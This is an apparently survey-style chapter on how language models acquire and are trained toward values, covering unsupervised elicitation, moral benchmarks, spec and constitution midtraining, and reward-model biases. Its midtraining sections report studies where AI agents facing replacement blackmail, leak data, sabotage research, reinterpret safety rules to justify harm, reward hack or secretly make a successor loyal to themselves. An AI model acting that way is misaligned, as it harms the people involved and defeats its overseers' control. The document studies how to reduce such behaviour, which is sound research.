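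Unsupervised elicitation also seems to match training on correct labels only when the training set is small. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, training on correct labels improved accuracy by around 10 points. Their unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some collapsed. They did not test ICM at that size. With more examples, correct labels may teach the model something new instead of only eliciting what it already knows.

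### The concept must be salient

ICM finds whatever concept best explains the labels to the model, so it works only if the wanted concept is salient to the model. Wen and colleagues designed a task that does not meet this condition. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". The prompt asked only which poem was better. As they expected, Llama 70B with ICM did no better than chance, because nothing the model has learned about good poems favours the sun.

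The sun poems are a mild failure, since 50% accuracy is easy to notice in a test. It is worse when another idea is more salient than the intended one, and the labels are consistent but track the wrong idea. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases. They tested CCS and a less compute-intensive method that reuses the model's predictions as examples, but not ICM itself.

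In one experiment, a line added to mathematics problems said that a professor endorsed one of two answers, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. A second experiment asked whether statements by politicians were factually correct. Almost every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy, even though the prompt specified accuracy.

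Another test mixed mathematics with political claims that have no objectively correct answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics. On a scale where 50% means about equal confidence in both, every method without suitable labels scored below 60%. Canavan and colleagues add in their summary of the study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, that the method of reusing predictions ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. This is a serious warning for moral questions, because people disagree about many of them and a coherent set of labels can hide the disagreement.

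An informal experiment with ICM suggests the same conclusion. In the online discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a commenter describes running the method on a set of everyday moral dilemmas and asking the system to explain its labels. The system had given one label to options that favoured restraint and keeping to principles, and the other to options that favoured assertive action and duty, which is a sensible way to sort dilemmas but doesn't separate right from wrong.

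### ICM on moral benchmarks

The main test of ICM on morality is *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026), which used four base models: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B.

Norm Bank contains about 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgements. A typical item is "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", which the model has to mark true or false. On a random sample of 2,024 items, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. When asked directly, Llama 3.1 8B was barely better than chance, but the 70B version scored about 75%. The chat versions of the Llama models scored about 8 points higher than the base versions.

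ETHICS is a set of short scenarios grouped by moral theory. In one commonsense item, someone feeds a neighbour's dog expired meat, and the model has to decide whether this was clearly wrong. The table shows some accuracies in per cent, first from prompting the base model directly and then from ICM.

| Type of item | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 65 → 86 | 67 → 96 | not stated |
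| Duty and justice | about 58 → 80 | not stated | just under 80 → 94 |
| Utilitarian | 52 → 60 | 49 → 60 | 76 → 82 |

On ETHICS, fine-tuning on human labels did better than ICM's labels themselves, but fine-tuning on ICM's labels closed the gap on most tasks. The comparison isn't quite even, because chat models were fine-tuned on the human labels and base models on ICM's.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the poor utilitarian scores to the difficulty of weighing consequences for different people. But their example item compares two versions of an afternoon playing hide and seek with a younger brother, who either giggles throughout or gets tired enough to nap. The model has to pick the more pleasant version, which requires very little weighing. The prompt also opens with a question about which statement is more "useful", and this may have lowered the scores.

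The third benchmark combines 38 statements from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, for example "homeless people have the right to own property". A model makes an error when it fails to affirm a right for a group. The average error rate was 11.97% for base models, 9.85% for chat models and 4.1% with ICM. The improvement was smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity, perhaps because people argue about these more in the models' training data.

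The lower error rate is hard to interpret. Thirty-one of the 38 statements should be marked true for every group, and the other seven, for example on slavery, should be marked false for every group. Mutual predictability favours this uniform labelling, whatever the model's biases about those groups. The statements are also ambiguous. "People from North Korea have the right to leave any country" is true as a moral claim but false as a description of how the government treats them. All the models made fewer errors when the statements used "should have" instead of "have", so some of the apparent bias probably came from labels that were correct as factual descriptions.

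### Whether the scores show latent moral knowledge

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that base models have "significant latent moral reasoning abilities". "Reasoning" is too strong, since the models gave one-word labels without explaining them. The results fit the narrower claim that base models have absorbed many common moral judgements, but some of the accuracy may have come from memorising the benchmarks.

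The ETHICS dataset is public and dates from 2021, years before Llama 3.1. Some of its longer scenarios come from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault, so the models may have seen both the story and the verdict. Norm Bank reuses material from ETHICS, so good results on both are not independent. Alizadeh and colleagues do not report checking for contamination, meaning test items in the training data.

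Wen and colleagues argue that contamination of their benchmarks is unlikely because the base models scored close to chance when asked directly. This argument is weak for any elicitation method, because methods such as ICM are supposed to bring out knowledge that direct questions miss, which would include memorised verdicts. The low scores may also be due to a formatting error. Shrivastava and colleagues found that prompts in the original ICM code ended with a stray space, which made Llama models predict a number instead of a word.

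Mistral 7B's 96% on commonsense items is high enough to warrant checking. Memorization could explain why the model scored so much higher on these items than on the utilitarian ones, but so could the large amount of ordinary moral talk on the web. Researchers could separate the two explanations by writing new scenarios of the same kind and comparing the scores. They could also search for the test items in OLMo 2's training data, which its developers have published. The consistency rule also needs checking, because Alizadeh and colleagues don't specify one for single claims like the one about the dog. A rule based on the correct labels, like the one for TruthfulQA, would leak answers here too.

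Even without contamination, accuracy on these benchmarks measures agreement with the annotators. The annotators for ETHICS were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the dataset excludes scenarios on which they disagreed. The benchmark therefore consists of cases where the common view is clear, and it can't show what ICM does when that view is wrong.

Theory suggests that ICM would follow the common view. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) analyse several methods that improve a model without outside feedback. They argue that the supervision is already in the pretrained model, and that searching for coherence works when the model's expectations are close to the process that produces correct answers. That process is arithmetic for school mathematics, but for a moral benchmark it is the opinion of a group of people. If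 developers trained a base model only on newspapers and sermons from a society that accepted slavery, the labels that fitted together best would probably approve of slavery, and a benchmark written by members of that society would mark them correct.

Qiu and colleagues compare the search for coherence to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for the state people reach by revising their moral principles and their judgements about cases until the two agree. ICM does only part of this, since it revises judgements about cases without producing explicit principles that could count against them.

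ICM also gives less weight to the model's initial judgements than the version of coherence that Qiu and colleagues analyse. In their version, the model judges the first claim with no labels in view, the second with one, and so on. A labelling that calls lying harmless therefore scores lower at the start, because it conflicts with the model's prior judgements. ICM predicts every label from all the others, so a strange set of judgements can score well if its members support one another. Philosophers have raised the same worry about reflective equilibrium, arguing that this kind of mutual support is circular.

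A model that judges moral questions well may not behave well. Turning its judgements into behaviour takes further training, as with the assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. In a preprint, Alizadeh and colleagues describe a similar experiment with moral judgements. A policy trained with ICM's labels won 71.7% of comparisons with one trained on human labels, but they don't say who or what judged the comparisons. The result is surprising because the reward model used to train the winning policy was no more accurate than the human-supervised one. They left the experiment out of the version published in conference proceedings.

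## Teaching the principles before fine-tuning

SAMI and ICM both depend on what the base model learned in pretraining, so a developer with unusual principles might get little from either. That developer can instead train the model on documents about the principles first, so that later training can build on what it learned from them. Researchers call this stage midtraining because it usually comes between pretraining and post-training.

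### Model spec midtraining

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) start from a model specification, or spec, which serves the same purpose as a constitution. They generate varied documents that discuss what the spec requires and why. They train the base model to predict the next token in these documents, as in pretraining, and then fine-tune it on chats in which an assistant behaves as the spec describes. The method needs no rankings of responses, but it is less strict than SAMI because these chats are demonstrations.

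The extra stage exists because demonstrations are ambiguous about motive. An assistant that refuses to leak a file may be protecting someone's privacy or obeying its employer, and the two motives would lead to different behaviour if the employer asked for the leak.

An experiment by Li and colleagues shows how documents can settle such an ambiguity. In the fine-tuning chats, an assistant expressed tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone with those tastes might value things that are cheap and easy to find, favour American products, or simply like those cheeses. Li and colleagues wrote one spec that explained the tastes by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They trained two copies of the base model Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about a different spec, then fine-tuned both on the same chats.

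The copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the copy trained on the pro-America documents endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. These results are averages over four training runs. Models trained on the documents and general instructions, but not on the cheese chats, showed the intended value less strongly.

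Li and colleagues call the chats a "cheese preference dataset", but the chats contain only an assistant's statements about what it likes, not rankings of responses.

Llama 3.1 8B's pretraining text must already have contained a lot about cheap goods and American culture. The documents taught the model which of these its assistant persona would value. The experiment therefore shows that documents can steer the model toward one of two explanations of its fine-tuning data, but not that they can teach a value absent from the pretraining text.

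### Agents facing replacement

The more serious test was for agentic misalignment, in which a model acting on its own takes unethical actions to preserve itself or its goals. The model handles a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning data contained only single questions and answers, with no tools or long documents.

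For this test Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also uses Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage a calm attitude towards being shut down. The comparison was fine-tuning on chats that include the assistant's reasoning, based on part of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains models to reason about written policies. The misalignment rates in per cent were:

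| Model | Before | Fine-tuning with reasoning | Midtraining, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 | 48 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54 | 14 | 7 |

Li and colleagues report that neither midtraining nor fine-tuning alone came close to the combination of the two. The gap is much clearer for Qwen2.5 than for Qwen3, where fine-tuning on chats with reasoning came within seven points of the combination. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning on chats without reasoning also beat fine-tuning on chats with reasoning for both models. That could help with oversight, because developers who read a model's reasoning to catch bad intentions have good reason not to train that reasoning to look good.

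Midtraining's advantage shrinks with more fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and raised the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. Midtraining helped at every size, and with it Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach a given misalignment rate, not counting the 41 million tokens of documents. But on Qwen3, fine-tuning with reasoning eventually caught up, and both approaches brought the misalignment rate close to zero. Either midtraining stops mattering with enough fine-tuning data, or the test had become too easy to show a difference.

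The test is also closer to the training than it first appears, because it covers the subject the spec was written about, though in a format new to the model. Both Qwen models had already been instruction-tuned, so the large reductions, unlike the results of the cheese experiment, are not results for base models.

### Rules with and without reasons

Developers disagree about whether a spec should consist mainly of explicit rules or explain the values behind them. Explaining the values might help a model decide what to do when no rule applies. But more rules would leave fewer such cases, and values may be too vague to constrain a model in an unfamiliar situation.

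To compare adding reasons with adding subrules, Li and colleagues wrote three specs with the same five core rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added the reasons for each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules until it was as long as the second. The documents and fine-tuning data had the same number of tokens for all three specs. Adding reasons and adding subrules both lowered misalignment.

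The clearest difference was in what the researchers call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm. The rates in per cent were:

| Model | Rules only | Rules with subrules | Rules with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20 | 12 | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 | 2 | 0 |

The two longer specs were the same length, so extra text can't explain why the one with reasons did better than the one with subrules. But the gap on Qwen3 is only two points, and the comparison covers only five rules and one kind of scenario.

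Anthropic found something similar when it tried to stop its models from misbehaving in such scenarios. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant passed up a chance to misbehave. The training scenarios closely resembled the tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Even so, the average misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%.

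They then generated the transcripts again with additional instructions in the system prompt, for example to be open about uncertainty and to work within established rules. They removed these instructions before training, as in context distillation. The assistant's decisions were the same as before, but its responses discussed the ethics of the situation. Training on these new transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%.

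Kutasov and colleagues also trained on a dataset in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one transcript, the security architect of a power grid asks how far to raise the limit on defensive measures that software may take without human approval. The assistant declines to name a number and suggests automating the measures that are easy to reverse while keeping people in charge of the riskier ones. Training on 3 million tokens of such advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of transcripts resembling the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

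The quality of this advice depended almost entirely on having Claude reread each draft response next to the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrite it to fit better, much like the revisions in the original Constitutional AI. Without the rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19 times as high. Rewriting may also have improved the responses in other ways, so reasons are not the only possible explanation for these improvements. The comparison of three specs better isolates the effect of reasons.

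### Documents about Claude's constitution

Kutasov and colleagues think the misbehaviour came from pretraining. Almost all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats. They argue that in a situation unlike those chats, a model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect, and much science fiction is about AIs that turn on people. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

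If that is right, better documents should help even when the rest of the training stays the same. The researchers generated 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that act in line with the constitution, none of them written to resemble the tests. They trained a base model on the stories and then on a small set of general chats. This model misbehaved significantly less often than one trained only on the chats. A much larger collection, which combined stories with documents about the constitution, lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling when the collection reached 350 million tokens.

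To get that many documents without constant repetition, Claude listed about a hundred types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. It then divided these into several thousand narrower ones, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI. It drafted documents of each kind, and a fresh copy of Claude rewrote them. The instructions banned overused names like Chen and Sarah and called for some documents critical of the constitution.

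The format also mattered. When Kutasov and colleagues converted the same documents into questions and answers, the trained models remembered the constitution less well and made up more about it. The researchers suggest that models learn facts mainly from documents, and that a chat full of unfamiliar claims may teach a model that assistants invent things.

Models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, so they had apparently done more than memorise it. But the models answered somewhat differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and even Claude Opus 4.5 did this.

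The effect lasted through further training. Kutasov and colleagues prepared several versions of a smaller Claude model, some with the constitution documents and one without, then trained them all with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions that had behaved better beforehand remained better behaved.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment test, whereas Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases. This is weaker evidence for the documents than it appears, because Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 directly on scenarios like those in the test and changed other parts of its safety training over the same period. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods prevent reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn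 reward by cheating.

### Pretraining on stories of aligned and misaligned AIs

Descriptions of how AIs behave may affect a model even if they state no principles. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One was trained on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AI takes the aligned action in one model's documents and the misaligned action in the other's.

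The test questions offer two actions. One describes an AI that is designing its successor and can either give it the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. Tice and colleagues drew 2,671 questions from articles and wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind for every one of them. They drew another 1,503 questions from textbooks and wrote no documents for these. The base models chose the misaligned action at these rates, in per cent:

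| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| With documents about misaligned AIs | 51 | 40 |
| With documents about aligned AIs | 9 | 6 |

There were thousands of documents for each article question, so a low score on those questions could largely reflect memorized answers. The textbook questions are a better test, and the aligned documents did just as well there. The misaligned documents didn't change scores on the textbook questions, so the evidence that stories of bad AIs make models worse rests more on the results of removing natural discussion of AI.

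All four models then went through the same instruction tuning and DPO. When the prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on misaligned documents also did better than the ordinary one, which seems inconsistent with the idea that models simply imitate the AIs described in their training data.

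Aligned documents worked almost as well when Tice and colleagues added them only at the end of training. Adding 500 million tokens of them in the last 1% of training led to a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing base model. However, average scores on tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 points.

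The models in this study are small, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting over many steps. The post-training also left out the long reinforcement learning on reasoning that frontier models now go through.

### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) filled some of these gaps. The researchers started with a model that had gone through normal pretraining and was about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents from Tice and colleagues, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of misaligned documents. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar problems, with no safety training.

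On the two-option questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, with training on the aligned documents giving the best results and training on the misaligned ones the worst. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions.

The order did not hold on seven chat-based tests, which covered deception in conversations adapted from ChatGPT traffic, compliance with OpenAI's model spec, and several other behaviours. On five of them, the copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same. The copy trained on aligned documents did better on a blackmail scenario, and the copy trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. Both scored at least as well as the copy trained on no extra documents. OpenAI suggests that training on any text about alignment may make the subject more prominent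 to a model, however the stories end.

The three copies were tested as agents for secret rule-breaking and for cheating on impossible coding tasks. Results on individual tests were mixed, and on average the copies did not differ significantly.

### Why the results differ

Li et al. and Kutasov et al. report large improvements from documents, while OpenAI found almost none outside the two-option questions. The studies differ in nearly every way that could affect the results.

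| | Li and colleagues | Kutasov and colleagues | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discussions of a spec and its reasons | Discussions of a constitution, and stories of AIs that fit it | Accounts of AIs choosing an aligned or misaligned action | Some of the documents from Tice and colleagues |
| Amount | 41 million tokens | Up to 350 million | 5.5 billion, or 500 million when added late | 340 million |
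| Model | Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Mid-sized and small Claude models | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar to o4-mini |
| Later training | Chats that demonstrate the spec | General chats, then harmlessness training in some runs | Instruction tuning and DPO, with some safety examples | Reasoning training, no safety examples |
| Main tests | Agents facing replacement | Blackmail, sabotage and framing | Two-option questions | Two-option questions, chats and agents |

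The later training is probably the most important difference. The Qwen models reached low misalignment rates after training on documents and then on matching demonstrations, and documents alone reduced misalignment far less. OpenAI didn't train its models on such demonstrations, so its result doesn't contradict the claim that the two stages work well together. The Claude models kept their advantage during reinforcement learning that rewarded harmlessness, which would tend to reinforce what the documents described in a way that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code does not.

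Content may also be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. OpenAI used accounts of AIs making choices, without a spec that explained the choices. Yet Anthropic's stories also improved behaviour when followed only by general chats. Those stories often narrated a character's reasoning in detail, and the documents from Tice and colleagues also include the AI's reasons for rejecting the alternative, so the difference in content is one of degree.

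Size is harder to assess. A model like o4-mini has presumably trained on far more text than a research model with 6.9 billion parameters, so the same number of documents would make up a smaller share of its training data. OpenAI accepts that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

The choice of tests explains some of the remaining disagreement. Blackmail is a central test in the Anthropic work and the only chat test on which OpenAI's aligned documents clearly did better than the misaligned ones. If OpenAI had reported only that test, its result would have looked like a modest success.

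### Later results on other models

In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, Google DeepMind researchers tried to repeat the approach with Gemini 3 Flash. They trained the model on documents in which Gemini has certain traits, then on chats that demonstrate those traits. The chats improved its behaviour on all the safety tests. The documents helped on most of them, often adding to the effect of the chats.

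Getting this far took weeks of failed attempts, many of which badly damaged the model's abilities. Starting from a pretrained model seemed to help, as did writing a fuller account of the traits that explained how to balance them. Documents based on a short list of traits tended to force each trait into situations where it didn't belong. The researchers did not test these changes separately, so this is closer to practical advice than to a finding.

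Their early models could list the intended traits when asked about important values, but did not reliably show them in conversation. Those models would have passed tests of what a model can say about its principles.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked more closely at how the documents interact with later training, using an invented world where an AI clerk assigns trading crews to voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a Charter, under which the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year goes first. Another described clerks who maximise profit. The main model was GLM-4.5-Air, which has 110 billion parameters.

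The researchers fine-tuned the model on 8,192 assignments where the Charter and profit led to the same choice, then tested it where the two conflicted. The version trained on the Charter documents followed the Charter 90% of the time, and the version trained on the profit documents chose profit 92% of the time. This agrees with the cheese experiment, though here the model was much larger and could not have known the rules from pretraining.

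Next they replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The Charter model now followed the Charter only 13% of the time, despite having been trained on 190 million tokens of documents about it. In conversation it still described and endorsed the Charter about as much as before, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change.

This collapse makes some sense, since the 164 assignments were the only fine-tuning data that distinguished the two motives, and the other 8,028 fit both equally well. The 164 were also examples of exactly the task in the test.

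In a harder test of the method, Baines and colleagues examined whether documents can teach rules that no demonstration covers. They left two of the Charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. The Charter documents raised compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53% on GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% on Gemma 3 27B. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced worked examples in the documents with general descriptions, so part of it came from those examples. In a second setting, an invented version of Python, compliance with the rules that had no demonstrations fell during fine-tuning.

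Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. On a version of Gemma 4, the Charter documents increased Charter-following choices by 34% when followed by supervised fine-tuning, but by 8% when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. A version that reasoned before choosing sometimes quoted the Charter word for word but still chose the most profitable crew. These results support the view that OpenAI's reasoning training explains much of its negative result.

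The invented Charter may be an unusually hard case. The instructions for writing its documents gave the clerk's objective as applying the Charter exactly, which explains much less than the spec on self-preservation does. This makes the Charter similar to the spec with bare rules, which generalised worst on the Qwen models. Baines and colleagues ran most of their conditions only once, and they expect that frontier developers have better methods than the public ones they copied.

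Other recent work found similar limits. Baines and colleagues report that Cho and colleagues found that constitutional midtraining helped in several settings, but helped less when the model faced active pressure or conflicting fine-tuning. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether documents could prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. It trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 200 million tokens of documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good conduct because it helps developers find flaws in their training environments. The model still became misaligned after it learned to reward hack. Tice and colleagues' aligned documents had also failed to prevent emergent misalignment.

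*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes starting much earlier, by adding first-person reflections based on a constitution to about 10% of pretraining documents, in the hope that a character formed throughout pretraining will be harder to erode. Revising the reflections whenever the constitution changed would take a lot of compute. A developer who adds the documents late can revise them with little compute, but has to search the later training data for examples that reward the opposite of the spec, and could easily miss a few hundred of them.

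## Where a model's knowledge of values comes from

SAMI, ICM and URIAL all rely on the idea that a model learns most of what it knows about values in pretraining, and that later steps mainly bring this out. Evidence about this idea can be confusing because "where" can refer to the training stage at which a model learns something, the part of the network that holds it, or the kind of thing learned (knowledge of norms or a disposition to act on them).

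The Charter experiments show that a model can know and endorse principles without being disposed to follow them. The model learned about the Charter from documents, but its choices came largely from fine-tuning. A few contrary examples in fine-tuning were enough to stop it from following the Charter, though the model still endorsed it.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known version of the idea is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in a 2023 paper. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment then teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with users. Their main evidence was LIMA, a strong assistant they made by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B on only 1,000 example responses.

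This claim is about training stages, and its implications for values are unclear. Most people would say that an assistant that declines to help with a burglary has different values from one that helps, even if both know burglary is wrong. Declining could also count as a format, though, like answering in a numbered list.

Lin and colleagues tested the hypothesis by comparing tuned models with their base models one token at a time. The tuned model first answers a query, always choosing its most probable token. At each position in that answer, the base model ranks every possible next token, given the query and the answer up to that point. A position is unshifted if the tuned model's token ranks first for the base model, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

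Here is how this would work for a refusal, with invented ranks:

| Token in the tuned model's answer | Rank in the base model | Type of position |
|---|---|---|
| I | 12 | shifted |
| 'm | 3 | marginal |
| sorry | 6 | shifted |
| , | 1 | unshifted |
| but | 1 | unshifted |
| I | 1 | unshifted |
| can't | 2 | marginal |
| help | 1 | unshifted |

Across 1,000 queries, Lin and colleagues found that 77.7% of positions were unshifted and 14.5% were marginal, leaving 7.8% shifted, although they give a range of 5% to 7% for the three pairs of models they compared. Words that carried the facts of an answer, such as "Chihuahua" in an answer about dog breeds, were mostly at unshifted positions. The shifted tokens were mainly stylistic, such as "Thank", "Here" and "Remember", but they also included words that begin a refusal or a warning, such as "sorry", "cannot" and "However". The differences were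 largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on.

### Why a few tokens can decide a refusal

The low share of shifted positions is good evidence that factual knowledge comes from pretraining. It is much weaker evidence about values, because the first few tokens can determine the rest of the answer. In the example, the base model predicts most of the refusal only because the answer already begins with "I'm sorry". If the answer had begun with "First", the base model would probably have continued with instructions.

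Suppose tuning raises a model's chance of opening with an apology from 2% to 95%, so that it goes from almost never refusing to refusing nearly every time. Given the same opening, though, the base and tuned models might continue in exactly the same way. A 100-token refusal could then have 97 unshifted positions, even though tuning had reversed the model's behaviour.

Ranks also hide changes in probability. If tuning raises the probability of a token from 0.5 to 0.9, the position usually counts as unshifted. But the probability of 20 such tokens in a row rises from about one in a million to about 12%, so sampling from the two models would produce very different text.

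Lin and colleagues' analysis shows that a base model can continue a refusal once it has begun. Whether the model would start one depends on its disposition, and the words that determine whether a response is a refusal are among those that tuning changes most.

### Measuring how much post-training has to add

The original hypothesis doesn't define "knowledge" or "superficial", so critics and supporters have often tested different claims. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a definition based on the length of computer programs. The complexity of a task $T$, for someone who already has a model with weights $\theta$, is the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a score of at least $\delta$:

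$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

The program may contain a prompt, fine-tuning examples or extra weights, all in compressed form. The hypothesis is then that pretrained models make many hard tasks possible with short programs. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so the researchers looked for short programs that worked well, whose lengths give an upper limit on it.

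A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the accuracy of the pretrained OLMo 3 32B on school mathematics to 72.2%. Without such a program, none of the three pretrained models tested scored above 29.6%. A program of 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%. Both programs are tiny compared with the terabytes of text used in pretraining.

Some pretrained models needed far larger programs to reach their best results. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, kept improving on the same problems until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about a kilobyte made almost no difference. Post-training made the ability much easier to reach, although it also included training data for this test.

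A common criticism, from Lambert and others, is that performance on many tasks keeps rising with more fine-tuning, which would be odd if the model already had the ability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that, under this definition, a model can reach a good score with little added information and still need much more to reach the best one.

The study tested mathematics, translation and following instructions, so it didn't test values directly. Under its definition, "refuse harmful requests" and "help with harmful requests" are both very short programs, because the model already knows a lot about what is harmful. The length of the program shows how much pretraining has contributed, but a difference of a few bits can determine whether the model uses its knowledge to avoid harm or to cause it. SAMI's opposing constitutions illustrate this, since both depend on the same understanding of harm.

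### Leanings that reward models inherit

Pretraining may also give a model leanings that later training doesn't remove. Developers usually build reward models from existing language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines ten leading reward models for such leanings, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma.

Llama-based and Gemma-based models scored single words as answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A dictionary from psychology identified words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", and words about communion, such as "love" and "friends". Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, so the models were not just favouring certain words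 regardless of the question.

The averages were a little under half a standard deviation apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the rankings followed a normal distribution, a random ranking from the higher group would exceed a random ranking from the lower group about 61% of the time. The leaning is also relative, since even for the Llama-based models, the ten highest-scoring tokens included more communion words than agency words on average.

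To find the source of the difference, Christian and colleagues measured the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to the same kinds of words. They found the same difference in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. This is the study's most direct evidence that the difference begins in pretraining, though it doesn't show which texts caused the difference.

They also searched for differences without using a list of words. A simple way is to compare the logarithms of a token's probability in the two models, much as DPO's implicit reward does. But this gives high scores to junk tokens that neither model would ever choose. If one model gives a token a probability of $10^{-12}$ and the other $10^{-9}$, the logarithms differ by 6.9. The researchers therefore weighted the difference by the token's average probability:

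$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

where $p$ is the probability in Gemma and $q$ the probability in Llama. The junk token now scores almost zero, while a word that goes from 0.1 to 0.6 scores about 0.63. For the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" had the highest score of all tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs of tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

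### How much preference data it takes to remove them

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to largely remove the gap between the two. Training on 100,000 pairs did not close the gap between either of them and a reward model built on Qwen, which leaned even more towards communion than Gemma's.

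Two existing reward models still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. They are probably an extreme case, because their developers used a method designed to preserve more of the original language model.

These training runs began from instruction-tuned models, so the starting gap could include effects of Meta's and Google's own post-training. The pretrained models show a matching split, which makes this less of a concern. A greater limitation is that ranking single words is far from ordinary conversation. Christian and colleagues expect the leanings to affect assistants trained with these reward models, but did not train any to check.

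If the leanings affect behaviour, they are a problem for methods that avoid preference data. SAMI's very light, label-free training seems unlikely to remove a leaning that persists after training on tens of thousands of human rankings, and people writing a constitution might not know to mention it.

### Fine-tuning and the opinions a model expresses

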